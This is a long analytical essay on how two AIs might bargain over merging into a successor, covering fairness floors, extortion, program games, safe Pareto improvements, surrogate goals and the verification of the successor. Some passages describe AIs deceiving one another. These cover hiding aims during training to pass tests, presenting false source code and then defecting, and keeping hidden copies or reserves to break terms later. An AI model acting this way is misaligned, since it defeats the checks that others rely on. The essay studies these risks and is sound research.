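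Tightening the test to cover conditional threats would be difficult because, as a reviewer of the proposal noted, they are hard to distinguish from conditional rewards. "I will burn your resources unless you pay" and "I will spare your resources if you pay" describe the same plan. The parties could forbid one and allow the other only if they agreed on what A was entitled to expect.

### A bomb in the house

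Diffractor's first extension to more than two players failed. It used the Shapley value, a standard way to divide a group's gains. Players join a team one at a time in random order, and each receives the amount they add to the team's value. Diffractor set a team's value by treating the team and everyone outside it as two players and calculating the ROSE value between them.

This method fails in an example with several housemates and a bomb. The bomb counts as a player, and it will explode unless somebody puts a dollar into it. If it explodes, every player gets 0. If it doesn't, the bomb gets −1 and the housemates get far more than 0. The bomb can guarantee itself 0 by exploding, so it will cooperate only if somebody pays it at least a dollar.

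But whichever team has the bomb must bear the cost of keeping it from going off, so a team is usually a dollar worse off when the bomb joins. If the bomb joins first or last, it adds 0. With ten housemates, nine of the eleven positions in the joining order are neither first nor last, so the bomb receives −9/11, or about −0.82. That is below its security level of 0, so it rejects the settlement and destroys the house.

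The final version drops the two big teams and puts the players in a random order of initiative. Earlier players choose actions knowing that they will have to pay later players just enough to go along. Each player then claims what it adds to the group of players ahead of it, and its ROSE value is the average of that amount over all possible orders. Diffractor proves that in every order, each player now gets at least its security level and at most its highest possible payoff before payments. Both bounds are 0 for the bomb, so it gets its dollar and doesn't explode.

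When the players can't freely pay each other, even this version may give several ROSE solutions, and the players will disagree about which to use. In a two-player bargaining game, each solution is at least as good for both players as a coin toss over who gets its favourite outcome. Diffractor suggests bargaining again over which solution to choose, with the worst of them as the new fallback. Each round should leave less to argue about, but a stubborn player could still threaten to wreck the whole agreement over what remains.

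### Refusing unfair demands at random

A party can also resist pressure without an agreed formula by making unfair demands unprofitable. In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI researcher who founded LessWrong, considers two programs that can read each other's code. They get 12 each if they always cooperate and 8 each if they never do. One offers to cooperate only on terms that give it 14 and the other 9. Yudkowsky would refuse, even though 9 is more than 8, because an agent that accepts such terms will never be offered better ones. But he would accept a deal that gave him 10 and the other side 11. The other side may sincerely think this split is fair, but it gets less than the 12 it could have had by agreeing that both always cooperate.

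In a later work of fiction, Yudkowsky turned this into a rule for refusing unfair offers at random. Suppose one player proposes how to divide $10, and both get nothing if the other refuses. The second player thinks $5 each is fair, but the first demands $6. The second accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6. The first player can then expect slightly less than $5 (5/6 of $6), so it would have done better to ask for half. The second still expects about $3.33, whereas a player who always refused unfair offers would get nothing.

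In the running example, A gets 0.72 even if B refuses, so B has to refuse more often. If B regards 0.18 as its fair share and A demands a 90-10 handshake, B should accept slightly less than five times in nine. A then expects just under 5/9 × 0.90 + 4/9 × 0.72 = 0.82, which is what it would have got from the fair division. B expects about 0.091, compared with 0.10 if it always gave in. B therefore gives up less than a hundredth of the resource to remove A's entire gain from demanding too much, provided A knows about the policy. If A makes the demand anyway, the chance of war is about 4/9.

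A loses more by resisting B's weapon. When B demands 0.33 instead of 0.18, A can make the demand unprofitable by giving in slightly less than two times in five. But if B goes ahead anyway, A expects only about 0.52, compared with 0.67 if it always gives in. A's policy is worthwhile only if B learns of it first and drops the threat. B could equally commit to threatening whatever A's policy is, which would make giving in A's best reply. The rule doesn't determine which of them can commit first, and if both commit, B fires the weapon three times in five.

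Honest disagreement about fairness can also leave both sides worse off. Yudkowsky assumes that each side already has its own idea of a fair outcome. If A thinks a fair split gives A 90% and B 10%, while B thinks it gives A 82% and B 18%, they may fight although neither is trying to exploit the other. A commenter on his post suggested giving each side what the other thinks it deserves. A would get 82%, B would get 10%, and the remaining 8% would be wasted. Neither could gain by exaggerating its own claim, because each side's opinion affects only the other's share. Another commenter objected that each side could then punish the other without losing anything itself.

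### The dispute over the baseline

To identify extortion, the parties must settle what each of them would have done if it could not make threats. Under Elhauge's contrived-threat test, A's threat of war in the standing example is not contrived, because A wants the resource and expects 0.72 from fighting, so it would go to war even if it couldn't threaten to. B's threat is contrived, because B would gain nothing from using its weapon and can benefit only from what A concedes to prevent its use. A ban based on this test would have the awkward result of removing the weaker side's threat but not the stronger side's.

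In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier set a baseline that restrains both sides by adapting a condition from John Locke, known as the Lockean proviso. It forbids one party to improve its position through an interaction that leaves another worse off than if the first party had been absent. Suppose A and B each held half the resource before they met. Without A, B would have kept 0.50, so the proviso rules out conquest, and it rules out B's weapon for the same reason. The bargain starts at 0.50 each, and the parties divide only what they gain by merging. The proviso is less helpful if both AIs arrive at an unclaimed resource together, because each would have had all of it without the other.

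Buchanan's *The Limits of Liberty* (1975) starts from conflict among people without law, who divide their effort between producing goods, stealing them and guarding them. Eventually nobody can gain by dividing their effort differently. Everyone would then benefit from a pact to disarm, but nobody will accept less from the pact than from the conflict, so its terms reflect what each person could have taken and held. Buchanan wrote that where some people are much stronger, the pact may resemble a slave contract, in which the weak work for the strong and keep a little more than bare subsistence.

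B's share depends heavily on the baseline. Buchanan starts from the war payoffs, 0.72 for A and 0.08 for B, and an equal split of the savings from avoiding war then gives B 0.18. Gauthier's baseline gives B at least 0.50, but A would rather fight than leave B more than 0.28.

Gauthier argued that A should care, using a story about masters who spend heavily on guards and whips to keep their slaves working. One master proposes a bargain in which the masters stop using force and the slaves keep serving on slightly better terms. Both sides would be better off. But once the guards are gone, the former slaves have no reason to keep serving, because only force had made the terms acceptable. Gauthier concluded that people can rationally keep an agreement only if its starting point was free of coercion.

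This argument also works against B. If B's weapon wins it an extra 0.15 and B then gives up the weapon, A has no reason to keep giving B the extra amount. Gauthier's argument also works only if the coercion stops while the victim can still withdraw. A can keep its army until the merged agent takes over, and by then B no longer exists and cannot withdraw.

Gauthier also thought that rational people would refuse to cooperate with anyone who insisted on exploitative terms, which would discourage such demands. Like random refusal, this may get B a better share, but only up to 0.28.

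### What a ban on threats would cost the weaker side

Banning threats can also conflict with guaranteeing B a floor. B's weapon reduces what A expects from war to 0.42, so the highest floor A will accept rises from 0.28 to 0.58. Suppose B wants to save an ecosystem that needs 0.40 of the resource. A will accept a floor of 0.40 if B has the weapon, but will fight rather than grant it if a ban takes the weapon away. B's protection is therefore self-enforcing only because of the threat that A sees as extortion.

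Relying on the weapon is also dangerous, because a war in which B uses it destroys half the resource. B might misjudge A and set off that war by demanding slightly too much.

A ban would bind A too, and its value to B depends on what A could otherwise do. If the worst A can do is leave B with nothing, the most it can threaten to take is B's 0.08. When both sides can make threats, the no-deal point is 0.42 for A and 0 for B, and an equal split gives B 0.29, compared with 0.18 under a ban. But A might be able to make things that B regards as worse than nothing, and if that could push B's no-deal payoff below −0.22, B would do better under the ban. In general, a ban favours whichever side can do less harm to the other, and this need not be the side that would lose the war.

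B also has no reason to give up its weapon without compensation. If A asks B to accept a ban, B can ask for the 0.15 it would have gained from its threat. The parties would have to agree on a ban before either knows who will have the better threats. The two equal AIs that each spent 0.10 on weapons would both have gained from such an agreement.

In *Convergence and Compromise* (Forethought, 2025), Moorhouse and the philosopher William MacAskill explain why such a ban may matter to more than the two parties. They consider a future in which groups with different moral views trade with one another, which could give many groups most of what they want. For example, people who care about nature could keep the Earth, while people who want as much happiness as possible settle distant galaxies. Superintelligent AIs could help by making contracts that nobody can break.

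The ability to make unbreakable commitments would help extortionists too. In one of Moorhouse and MacAskill's examples, Bob cares about the mistreatment of animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat large numbers of animals unless Bob gives her resources for projects he considers worthless. Whether or not he gives in, he will probably think the world is worse than if she had never existed. A group with good values may also be less willing to make threats, and so could lose most of its resources to extortion even if nobody carries out a threat.

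Carrying out even a few threats could be disastrous if bad things matter more than good ones, or take fewer resources to produce. Suppose the harm that someone can do with a unit of resources outweighs a hundred times the good that someone else can do with it. Then spending 1% of all resources on executed threats would more than cancel the good done with the other 99%. MacAskill warns in Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, a summary of the paper, that unless people prevent threats, the future could lose much of its value or even turn out worse than nothing.

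Moorhouse and MacAskill say they have not studied threats in depth, and they note that little has been written publicly about them, partly because discussing threats may encourage them. Some researchers hope that AIs could adopt surrogate goals, decoys that draw threats away from what an AI values. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that all parties would agree to a legal system that reliably prevented threats, or that such a system would be stable. B, for example, would have reason to object, because a ban would take away the weapon that makes a floor of 0.40 possible but leave A with the army that makes B need a floor.

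## Enforcing terms through programs that can read each other

B gains little from a floor, a veto or a ban on threats if A can sign the terms and then ignore them. Unlike people, two AIs may be able to prevent this by each handing its decision to a program that the other can read before either acts.

In a program game, which the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied in 2004, each player submits a program instead of choosing an action. The programs read each other, and each then outputs the action its player will take. A program is therefore a conditional commitment, a promise that depends on what the other side has promised. Governments could make such commitments without computers. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) mentions that countries negotiating over the climate might pass laws that bind them only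 if other countries' laws contain certain terms.

The usual illustration is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. They get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, so two rational players who meet once get 1 each. In 1984 the economist R. Preston McAfee described a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and otherwise defects. In *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2024) call this program CliqueBot and work out how it does against two simpler programs.

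| Your program | Your payoff if the rival always cooperates | If the rival always defects | If the rival is CliqueBot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always cooperate | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Always defect | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| CliqueBot | 3 | 1 | 2 |

The best reply to CliqueBot is another CliqueBot, so two players who both submit it cooperate and have no reason to switch. Binmore's argument about fairness depends on players expecting to meet again. CliqueBot punishes a defector in the same game, so it would also work in a value handshake, which happens only once.

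CliqueBot compares texts because if each program ran the other to predict its move, neither would ever finish. (DiGiovanni and colleagues follow the usual practice of assuming that all programs halt.) But comparing texts is fragile, since a stray space in one copy would make both programs defect.

### Two programs for a floor of 0.25

A and B could use the same trick to agree on a floor of 0.25:

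- A's program: "This program acts for A. If the other program matches this one after the first sentence, merge on terms that leave B at least 0.25. Otherwise, go to war."
- B's program: "This program acts for B. If the other program matches this one after the first sentence, merge on terms that leave B at least 0.25. Otherwise, go to war."

If both submit these programs, A gets 0.75 and B gets 0.25. If A submits anything else, B's program goes to war and A expects 0.72. If B submits anything else, B expects 0.08. Neither side can gain by switching programs, so the floor is self-enforcing when they sign.

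The programs enforce a bad deal for B just as reliably as a better one. If both give B 0.08 instead of 0.25, A gets 0.92 and B gets exactly what it expects from war, so B still can't gain by submitting a different program. At 0.09, B would strictly prefer to merge.

Adam Kalai, Ehud Kalai, Ehud Lehrer and Dov Samet proved a general result of this kind in 2010, the commitment folk theorem. Conditional commitments can sustain any outcome that gives each player at least its security level. Much like the two programs above, each player commits to do its part if the others have made matching commitments, and otherwise to hold whoever deviated down to that player's security level.

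The equilibria allowed by the theorem include some very poor outcomes. Matching programs could sustain a merger that leaves a tenth of the resource idle and gives A 0.80 and B 0.10, since both still do better than in a war. Two programs that always fight are also in equilibrium, because neither AI can stop the war by changing its own program. If A had a weapon that would leave B with nothing after a war, programs that threatened to use it could keep B's share at 0.

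Readable code can make A's floor credible, but it also makes extortion easier because it can make B's threat credible. B would have no reason to use its weapon once talks had failed, but it could use a program that fires the weapon whenever A refuses its terms, and A could see from the code that it will fire. Matching programs could then sustain any share for B up to 0.58.

### Escrow without a judge

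Smart contracts already work somewhat like this. They are programs that run on a blockchain, a record shared by many computers so that no single party can alter it. A smart contract can hold both sides' money and release it automatically when certain conditions are met. DiGiovanni and colleagues mention smart contracts as a way to carry out commitments that depend on other parties' contracts.

Suppose Loral and Austin had put their revised prices into such a contract. The program would have checked that the parts had arrived and then paid Austin the higher price. Unlike the New York court, it could not have taken Austin's threat into account. Loral could still sue over a payment made by a smart contract, because a court can order Austin to return the money whatever the program did. Two superintelligences using such a contract would have no court to order repayment.

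Reliable enforcement can even encourage extortion. A kidnapper and a hostage's family have good reason to distrust each other, since either could break the deal after the other has kept it. An escrow program that released the ransom once the hostage was safe would solve this problem, but it would also make kidnapping more profitable. Courts protect people partly by refusing to enforce such bargains, which makes extortion less attractive.

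A and B could try to write into their programs the grounds on which a judge might refuse to enforce a deal. A clause that cancels the merger if B gets less than 0.15 is just a floor, and A would have to accept it. Another clause could cancel the merger over contrived threats, in Elhauge's sense. A court has to guess what a party would have done if it could not make threats, but a program that could read the other side's code might be able to check. Better checking wouldn't help B, though, because B's weapon counts as a contrived threat and A's war does not.

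### When both sides lock in a demand

The folk theorem describes outcomes in which each program is the best reply to the one the other side submitted. If A and B write their programs separately, each can only guess what the other will submit.

DiGiovanni and colleagues show how this goes wrong with two AI assistants arranging a meeting for their employers. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first employer and 1 to the second, slot 2 is worth 1 to the first and 3 to the second, slot 3 is worth 1 to each, and no meeting is worth 0. Each assistant thinks the other has probably submitted a program that proposes its own employer's favourite slot but accepts a different one if the opposing program proposes it unconditionally. The best reply to such a program is to propose one's own employer's favourite slot unconditionally. Both assistants do this, so there is no meeting, even though both programs were readable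 and each assistant chose sensibly given its beliefs.

The stakes are higher in an example from *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026), which describes the plans of the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with the worst risks from advanced AI. Two AIs can each build a successor that will always demand 60% of a contested resource. Because each AI needs time to verify what the other has done, both may lock in the demand before either sees that the other has done the same. Their successors then can't reach an agreement.

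Putting numbers on the example shows why an AI might take this risk. Suppose the AIs are equally strong and war would destroy half the resource, so each expects 0.25 from fighting. If neither locks in a demand, they split the resource equally. If only one does, it gets 0.60 and the other accepts 0.40. An AI that thinks its rival has locked in with probability q then expects

0.60(1 − q) + 0.25q if it locks in, and 0.50(1 − q) + 0.40q if it does not.

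Locking in is better whenever the risk, q, is below 0.4, so two AIs that each put q at 0.3 will both lock in and go to war. If war destroyed only a fifth of the resource, each would expect 0.40 from fighting, and locking in would be better at any q below 1.

Each AI could instead promise to drop its demand if it finds that the other has made an incompatible one. DiGiovanni doubts this would solve the problem. An AI may fear that a rival that sees this promise will exploit it by making a high demand. It may therefore prefer to keep its own demand unconditional.

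### Safe Pareto improvements

If A and B can't agree on how to divide the resource, they might still agree on a less destructive way to fail. In 2022 the computer scientists Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced safe Pareto improvements, which are changes in how parties bargain that leave none worse off, whatever strategies they started with. They imagined people who send delegates to play a game for them and don't know how likely the delegates are to play in any particular way. By default, each person tells their delegate to pursue that person's real goals. The people can jointly change these instructions so that nobody does worse, however the delegates would have played.

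In an example from DiGiovanni and colleagues, two parties who would otherwise fight over a territory tell their delegates to hold a lottery instead. Each side's chance of winning the lottery equals its chance of winning the war. For AIs A and B, this means a lottery for the whole unit in which A has a 90% chance and B has a 10% chance, so their expected shares are the same as under the 90-10 handshake. The lottery and the handshake are both safe Pareto improvements on war, but neither makes the terms fair to B.

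A surrogate goal is another kind of safe Pareto improvement, designed to make threats less harmful. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* traces the idea to unpublished 2016 work by Oesterheld and the name to a 2017 blog post by Tobias Baumann. A could use a surrogate goal against B's weapon.

1. Before B makes any threats, A gives its successor a strong dislike of something harmless, such as B growing a certain useless crystal. The successor gives in to a threat to grow the crystal slightly more readily than to a threat to use the weapon.
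2. B can choose which threat to make. The crystal wins concessions slightly more often, so B threatens to grow it.
3. If A's successor gives in, B gets what the weapon would have won.
4. If the successor refuses, B grows the crystal and A's resources escape the weapon.

Suppose A gives in to B's demand for 0.33 with probability 0.4, as in the earlier policy of random refusal. With the crystal as the target, each refusal leads to an ordinary war, so A expects 0.4 × 0.67 + 0.6 × 0.72 = 0.70, compared with 0.52 if B used its weapon. B expects about 0.18 in both cases.

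A will be tempted to cheat, because its original goal gives it no reason to care about crystals and is best served by refusing every time and taking the 0.72 from war. But if B expected this, it would go back to threatening A's resources. A therefore has to bind its successor to treat the crystal as a real loss. DiGiovanni notes that an AI can do this without changing its preferences broadly, as long as it responds to the harmless threat as it would to a real one. A surrogate goal does not stop extortion, since B can still demand 0.33 and A still gives in as often as before.

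### Renegotiation programs

Programs that can read each other offer another way to reduce the harm from failure. In the simplest version, from DiGiovanni and colleagues, each AI starts with a default program, the one it would have submitted anyway, and wraps it in another program that works as follows.

1. Check whether the other side has also submitted a renegotiation program. If not, run the default.
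2. If it has, work out what would happen if the two defaults played each other.
3. Look up the improvement that each side proposes on that outcome.
4. If both propose the same one, carry it out. If they differ, do what the defaults would have done.

DiGiovanni's 2026 agenda applies this to something close to a value handshake. Two agents are negotiating over the values of a successor, and each will try to take over if they fail to agree. They submit their programs to a central server at the same time. One program demands a 50% share of the successor's values no matter what. The other demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if it doesn't get it. The demands add up to more than 100%, so the second program would set off the device.

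With renegotiation programs, the agents still demand 50% and 80% and fail to agree. But each has proposed that if talks fail, both should try to take over without using doomsday devices. The proposals match, so they fight without them. They could do even better by agreeing to honour the result of a simulated war. DiGiovanni mentions a historical precedent, single combat, in which two champions fight in place of their armies.

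Renegotiation doesn't show that 50% is a fairer demand than 80%, and it adds a new choice to disagree about. After a failed negotiation, A might accept only a lottery with nine-to-one odds, while B accepts only a fair coin flip. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the selection problem. If neither A nor B gives way, their proposals don't match and they go to war after all.

### A guaranteed minimum

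DiGiovanni and colleagues partly solve the selection problem by letting each program propose a list of fallback outcomes, which can depend on the other side's program. If the lists overlap, a rule set in advance picks a shared outcome such that there is no other shared outcome both sides would prefer. If they don't overlap, the default outcome stands.

Their theorem guarantees each player at least the lowest payoff it gets in any Pareto efficient outcome. In the meeting game, the efficient outcomes are slots 1 and 2, and each employer gets at least 1 in both. Each is therefore guaranteed 1, the payoff from meeting in slot 3. Macé and colleagues point out that two nuclear powers would avoid annihilation if both would rather yield to any demand than be annihilated.

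To see how the proof works, suppose A and B have weapons that would leave each with a payoff of −0.5 if talks failed, where 0 means getting none of the resource. Every division of the whole resource is efficient, including giving everything to A or everything to B, so the guaranteed minimum for each is 0.

1. A starts with a program that would lead to −0.5 against B's. It adds to its list every outcome in which B gets exactly 0 and A gets anything from 0 to 1.
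2. If B's list contains none of these outcomes, nothing changes. If it contains one, A gets at least 0 instead of −0.5. Either way, A is no worse off for having added them.
3. B reasons in the same way and adds every outcome in which A gets exactly 0 and B gets anything from 0 to 1.
4. The two additions share one outcome, in which both sides get 0. If the lists have nothing else in common, the resource goes unused and nobody fires.

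The second step could fail if B reacted to A's additions by removing other outcomes from its own list. The theorem therefore assumes each player is certain that the other side will change its list, if at all, only by adding some of the same outcomes. The reason is that A's additions never give B more than complete surrender would, so B seems to have nothing to gain from bargaining harder in response. Each player must also be certain that a program that doesn't renegotiate will treat a renegotiation program exactly as it would treat the default inside it.

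The proof also requires that the players know each other's payoffs, can read each other's code perfectly and choose their programs independently. They must also prefer to add an outcome to their lists when doing so doesn't change their expected payoffs. If A is indifferent and leaves the extra outcomes out, the guarantee fails.

A may have reason not to offer B anything better than 0. If A's list included an outcome that gave B 0.10, B might strike off the outcomes that are better for A to get that 0.10, and A would then lose its chance of a more favourable deal. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that some beliefs give players no reason to offer each other more than the minimum, even if they can renegotiate repeatedly.

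Lukas Finnveden has since pointed out a flaw in the argument. A's program offers the fallback to any program that renegotiates, however aggressively. B used to risk ending up with −0.5 if it held out for a large share, but now it risks ending up with only 0, so it may well hold out for more. In *Update for readers*, a note on Macé and colleagues' post, one of the three calls the argument "pretty questionable" and suggests offering the fallback only to programs that don't punish the offer, but isn't very confident that this works. The post used to call the assumptions about beliefs mild, but a July 2026 revision calls them arguably strong.

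Even if the repair succeeds, the theorem's guarantee helps a side only when failure would be worse for it than surrender. It won't help B in the standing example, because B's lowest payoff in any efficient division is 0 and war already gives it 0.08. Counting only the divisions that both sides prefer to war doesn't help either, because the lowest payoffs are then the war payoffs, 0.72 and 0.08.

B's minimum would be higher if the AIs wanted partly different things. If A had no use for 0.15 of the unit, every efficient outcome would leave that part to B, so B's minimum would be 0.15. Otherwise, the theorem's floor only protects against disaster, and B's share of the resource still depends on bargaining. But the floor would be self-enforcing in an unusually strong sense, because each AI would choose it without their first agreeing on what is fair.

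### Why an AI might refuse to take part

A safe Pareto improvement leaves both sides at least as well off as their original strategies would have, but it may also change which strategies they choose. Suppose A and B were going to split the savings from peace equally, giving B 0.18. They then agree to hold the nine-to-one lottery if talks fail. A now expects 0.90 from failure instead of 0.72, so it has no reason to settle for 0.82, and B ends up with 0.10. B would have done better to refuse the lottery, even though both sides prefer it to war.

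This resembles moral hazard in insurance, where people take more risks because they have cover. B should join only if A's demands won't rise as a result, but researchers haven't settled exactly what that requires. DiGiovanni describes two possible conditions. Participation independence means an AI demands the same amount whether or not its counterpart takes part. Foreknowledge independence means it demands what it would have demanded if it had known beforehand that its counterpart would not take part.

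An AI can meet the first condition without meeting the second. For example, it might demand 60% from everyone because it expects most rivals to accept a less destructive fallback, but it would have demanded only 50% if it had expected them to refuse. The higher demand makes a real war more likely with a rival that does refuse. Reading the AI's program may not reveal this, because the code shows how the AI treats a rival that refuses the fallback, but not what its author would have written with different expectations.

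An AI may also gain by not taking part. Refusing a milder fallback can make it look more willing to fight, which might lead a rival that knows little else about it to give way. *Research*, the Center on Long-Term Risk's list of its work, includes this kind of signalling among three obstacles to taking part, along with higher demands and the selection problem.

Who commits first also matters. The theorem assumes that both sides choose independently, but a real AI might announce its program early to influence its rival. DiGiovanni reports that in unpublished work the main argument doesn't seem to need this assumption, though this result still needs checking. Surrogate goals are arguably more sensitive to timing. If A decides how much to demand before adopting the crystal as a goal, it knows that threats will soon harm nothing it currently cares about. An AI that already dislikes the crystal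 has a reason to be more careful.

Early decisions could also rule these methods out by accident. DiGiovanni imagines developers who forbid their AI to change its values without human approval, which seems a sensible precaution. If a war then killed everyone who could give approval, the AI could no longer adopt a surrogate goal. The developers could have prevented this by making a narrow exception for surrogate goals when no human can be reached.

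### Promises that can be checked afterwards

Many of these schemes require one side to see how the other makes decisions. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, look for safe Pareto improvements based on promises that anyone can check by watching what the parties do. The simplest is a promise not to use a certain option. In one example, Alice is a lawyer who can hide loopholes in a contract, so Bob insists on a simple contract that is worse for both of them. If Alice publicly promises not to use loopholes, Bob can accept a more flexible contract, and each gains 1 whatever they go on to demand. B, by contrast, would lose 0.15 by giving up its weapon.

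Sauerberg and Oesterheld also propose token games. Two countries dispute a seaway that melting ice has opened, and each can claim it by diplomatic announcement or by sending its navy. Instead of acting at once, each writes its choice on paper, and they reveal their choices together. They have promised to follow the result with real actions, chosen by lottery where necessary, that give them the average payoffs in the last column.

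| What the countries choose | Payoffs if they act at once | Payoffs in the token game |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both announce | 2 and 2 | 3.2 and 3.2 |
| The first sends its navy, the second announces | 5 and 0 | 5 and 2 |
| The first announces, the second sends its navy | 0 and 5 | 2 and 5 |
| Both send their navies | −10 and −10 | −4 and −4 |

Each token payoff is 0.6 times the original payoff, plus 2. The token game therefore gives both countries the same incentives as the original, and Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume that the countries will play both games the same way. Neither country ends up worse off, whatever the two would have done in the original game.

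No token game can help A and B in the standing example. They already have several efficient divisions available, and no token game can improve on any of them for both sides. A token game must rescale each side's payoffs evenly, so keeping the payoffs from two efficient divisions unchanged fixes the whole scale and leaves war as bad as before. Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove this for two-player games in general.

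A and B could do better if each could credibly reveal what it would have done by default. They could then replace war with the lottery and keep every other outcome the same. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that when all players can credibly reveal their defaults, a safe Pareto improvement exists whenever the original game still has an inefficient outcome after its plainly inferior options are removed. Renegotiation programs meet this requirement by putting the default in code that the other side can read.

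A player may break an agreement even when others can detect it. In Sauerberg and Oesterheld's seaway example, the countries get average payoffs of 5 and 2 from a lottery that gives the first a two-thirds chance of taking the whole seaway with its navy. If the second country loses, it must accept a payoff of −1, though it could get 10 by claiming only the disputed part and letting international outrage turn on the first. Sauerberg and Oesterheld rely on reputation or legal contracts to prevent this, but two AIs about to merge have neither. A program game avoids the problem because the submitted program acts for its player, but B can rely on that only if A has no army outside the program's control.

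## Whether the terms survive the merger and later shifts of power

A completed merger seems to solve the problem of A's army, because A hands over the army with everything else and no separate party remains to break the terms. According to Dai, the two AIs need to check the successor only once, while they build it.

The argument depends on three conditions. Both AIs must be able to tell that the successor is what they agreed to build, neither may keep back copies of itself or hidden resources, and the successor must preserve B's floor whenever it redesigns itself.

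### Checking the successor

Suppose A and B agree on a floor of 0.25 and expect to build the successor correctly with probability r. If they fail, it pursues goals that neither wants, and both get nothing. A signs only if 0.75r is at least 0.72, so it must be at least 96% sure of success. B needs 0.25r to be at least 0.08, so 32% is enough. A needs a higher chance of success because it has more to lose, and it will want a lower floor in return for taking the risk.

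| Chance of building the successor correctly | Highest floor A accepts | Lowest floor B accepts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.00 | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| 0.95 | 0.24 | 0.084 |
| 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.089 |
| 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

If the chance of building the successor correctly is below 0.80, no floor satisfies both AIs. In general, merging is better than war only if the chance of failing to build the successor correctly is smaller than the fraction of resources that war would destroy.

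Sabotage is a different risk, because one side gains from it. With a floor of 0.25, B does better by signing than by fighting, even if it thinks there is a two-in-three chance that A has rigged the successor to give B nothing. A therefore has little reason to make inspection easy, and B's signature doesn't show that the inspection was reliable.

People are far from being able to make such checks. In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson (2025) notes that designers cannot yet reliably detect when and why even rudimentary AI systems pursue particular subgoals, citing a 2025 review by Sharkey and colleagues of open problems in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network. He adds that an advanced AI may have strong incentives to hide its aims during training, so a successor could pass all of A's and B's tests and still not be what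 they agreed on. A forum post, *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well?*, compares AIs reading each other's source code to people trying to cooperate by looking at each other's MRI scans.

Dai would reply that A and B are checking a new AI, which is easier than checking an old one. That is plausible if they write the successor's objective as explicit code, but much less so if they train the successor the way people now train neural networks, because its code would then reveal little about its goals. Superintelligences may be far better than people at checking an AI's goals, but each would also be looking for tampering by another superintelligence.

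### Copies and hidden resources

Even a perfect check of the successor doesn't show that A has stopped running. In *Proof of Collusion*, a forum discussion, a commenter called Nisan describes how an AI could deceive you. It writes a program that cooperates if and only if you do, presents it as its own source code, and defects once you have cooperated. Everything the AI proved about that program was true, but other code made its decisions.

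Nisan thinks an AI could prove that it is the program it claims to be by combining safeguards such as secure enclaves (sealed parts of a chip), secure boot (a check that a machine starts only approved software) and audits of the factories that make the chips. Two AIs from different galaxies would have to audit every factory that either might have built anywhere.

The handover itself is easier to protect. A and B can program the successor to act exactly as A would have if only A hands over its resources, and likewise for B. Neither then loses anything by going first. This deters either party from keeping all its resources, but one could still hide a small reserve.

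The danger from a reserve depends on how destructive war is. Suppose a hidden copy of A attacks a merged agent that gives 0.75 of the unit to A's goals. If war destroys a fifth of the unit, the copy gets 0.80 by winning. If it loses, the merged agent still devotes three quarters of the remaining 0.80, or 0.60, to A's goals. Attacking is worthwhile only if the copy's chance of winning is above 0.75, which is unlikely when the merged agent holds nearly everything. But if war destroys only 2%, losing leaves A's goals with only slightly less than 0.75, and attacking is worthwhile at any chance above about 0.06.

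A penalty would help deter an attack. If the terms give everything to B's goals once a copy of A attacks, the copy needs at least a 0.77 chance of winning for an attack to be worthwhile, even in the less destructive war. But B would then have a reason to forge a copy of A and stage an attack.

### Keeping the floor through redesign

According to a standard argument, a capable agent will preserve its own goals. An agent that wants to make thumbtacks, for example, won't make itself indifferent to them, because it would then make fewer. This argument applies to the fairness floor only if the floor is one of the merged agent's goals, and it may not be.

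If the merged agent maximises a weighted sum and a separate rule imposes the floor, the rule lowers the agent's score. The standard argument implies that the agent will drop the rule when it redesigns itself, unless something prevents it. B should instead ask for an objective that contains its share, such as the weighted product with powers of 0.75 and 0.25. Any new version that gave B less than 0.25 would then score lower on the agent's current objective.

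Mistakes can still accumulate. If each redesign carries an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of losing B's share, the share has only about a 37% chance of surviving a thousand redesigns. The merged agent would want to catch these mistakes, but if it misses one, it will check later versions against the altered objective. If A's human makers can still change A and whatever A builds, B has to trust them too.

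There is no direct evidence on whether the terms would survive, because nobody has built an agent that combines two rivals' goals and then rewrites itself. B's best protection is to make sure, before it gives up anything, that the successor's objective is explicit and includes B's share.

### Merging a piece at a time

Parties who doubt the successor could transfer their resources in instalments and stop if something goes wrong. But each instalment may change who would win a war. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), by the political scientist James Fearon, gives the example of some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland. Stalin seems to have thought he needed them to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused to hand them over, largely because they expected him to use the advantage to demand more, and the Winter War of 1939 followed.

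Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, reports a later result of Fearon's about bargains of this kind. If small concessions cause only small changes in power, the two sides never fight. One side keeps asking for a little more, always leaving the other just willing to accept. Fighting can start when a single concession, such as giving up a mountain pass, abruptly shifts the odds of winning. In Powell's version, where war destroys a fraction d of the resources, only a jump of at least d/(1 − d) is sure to cause a war. This threshold is 0.25 in the standing example.

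A and B should therefore hand over their resources in small, matched lots. A would rather fight than make a single transfer that cut its chance of winning from 0.90 to 0.60. But by Fearon's result, if A sets the pace, it can take B's resources slowly enough that B never has a reason to fight, and B can end up with almost nothing.

A and B could also merge only some of their functions. In his paper for Forethought, Moorhouse suggests that great powers centralise functions they both perform, so that each comes to rely on the other, as the members of the European Union did with trade and currency. He also mentions a proposal by Goldstein and Salib (2025) that the major powers develop frontier AI jointly. Dependence helps B by making war more destructive, which raises the highest floor A will accept. But this works only while A needs the shared functions and can't run them alone. Both still exist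 after a partial merger, so A can break the terms and B can object if it does.

### When the stronger side keeps getting stronger

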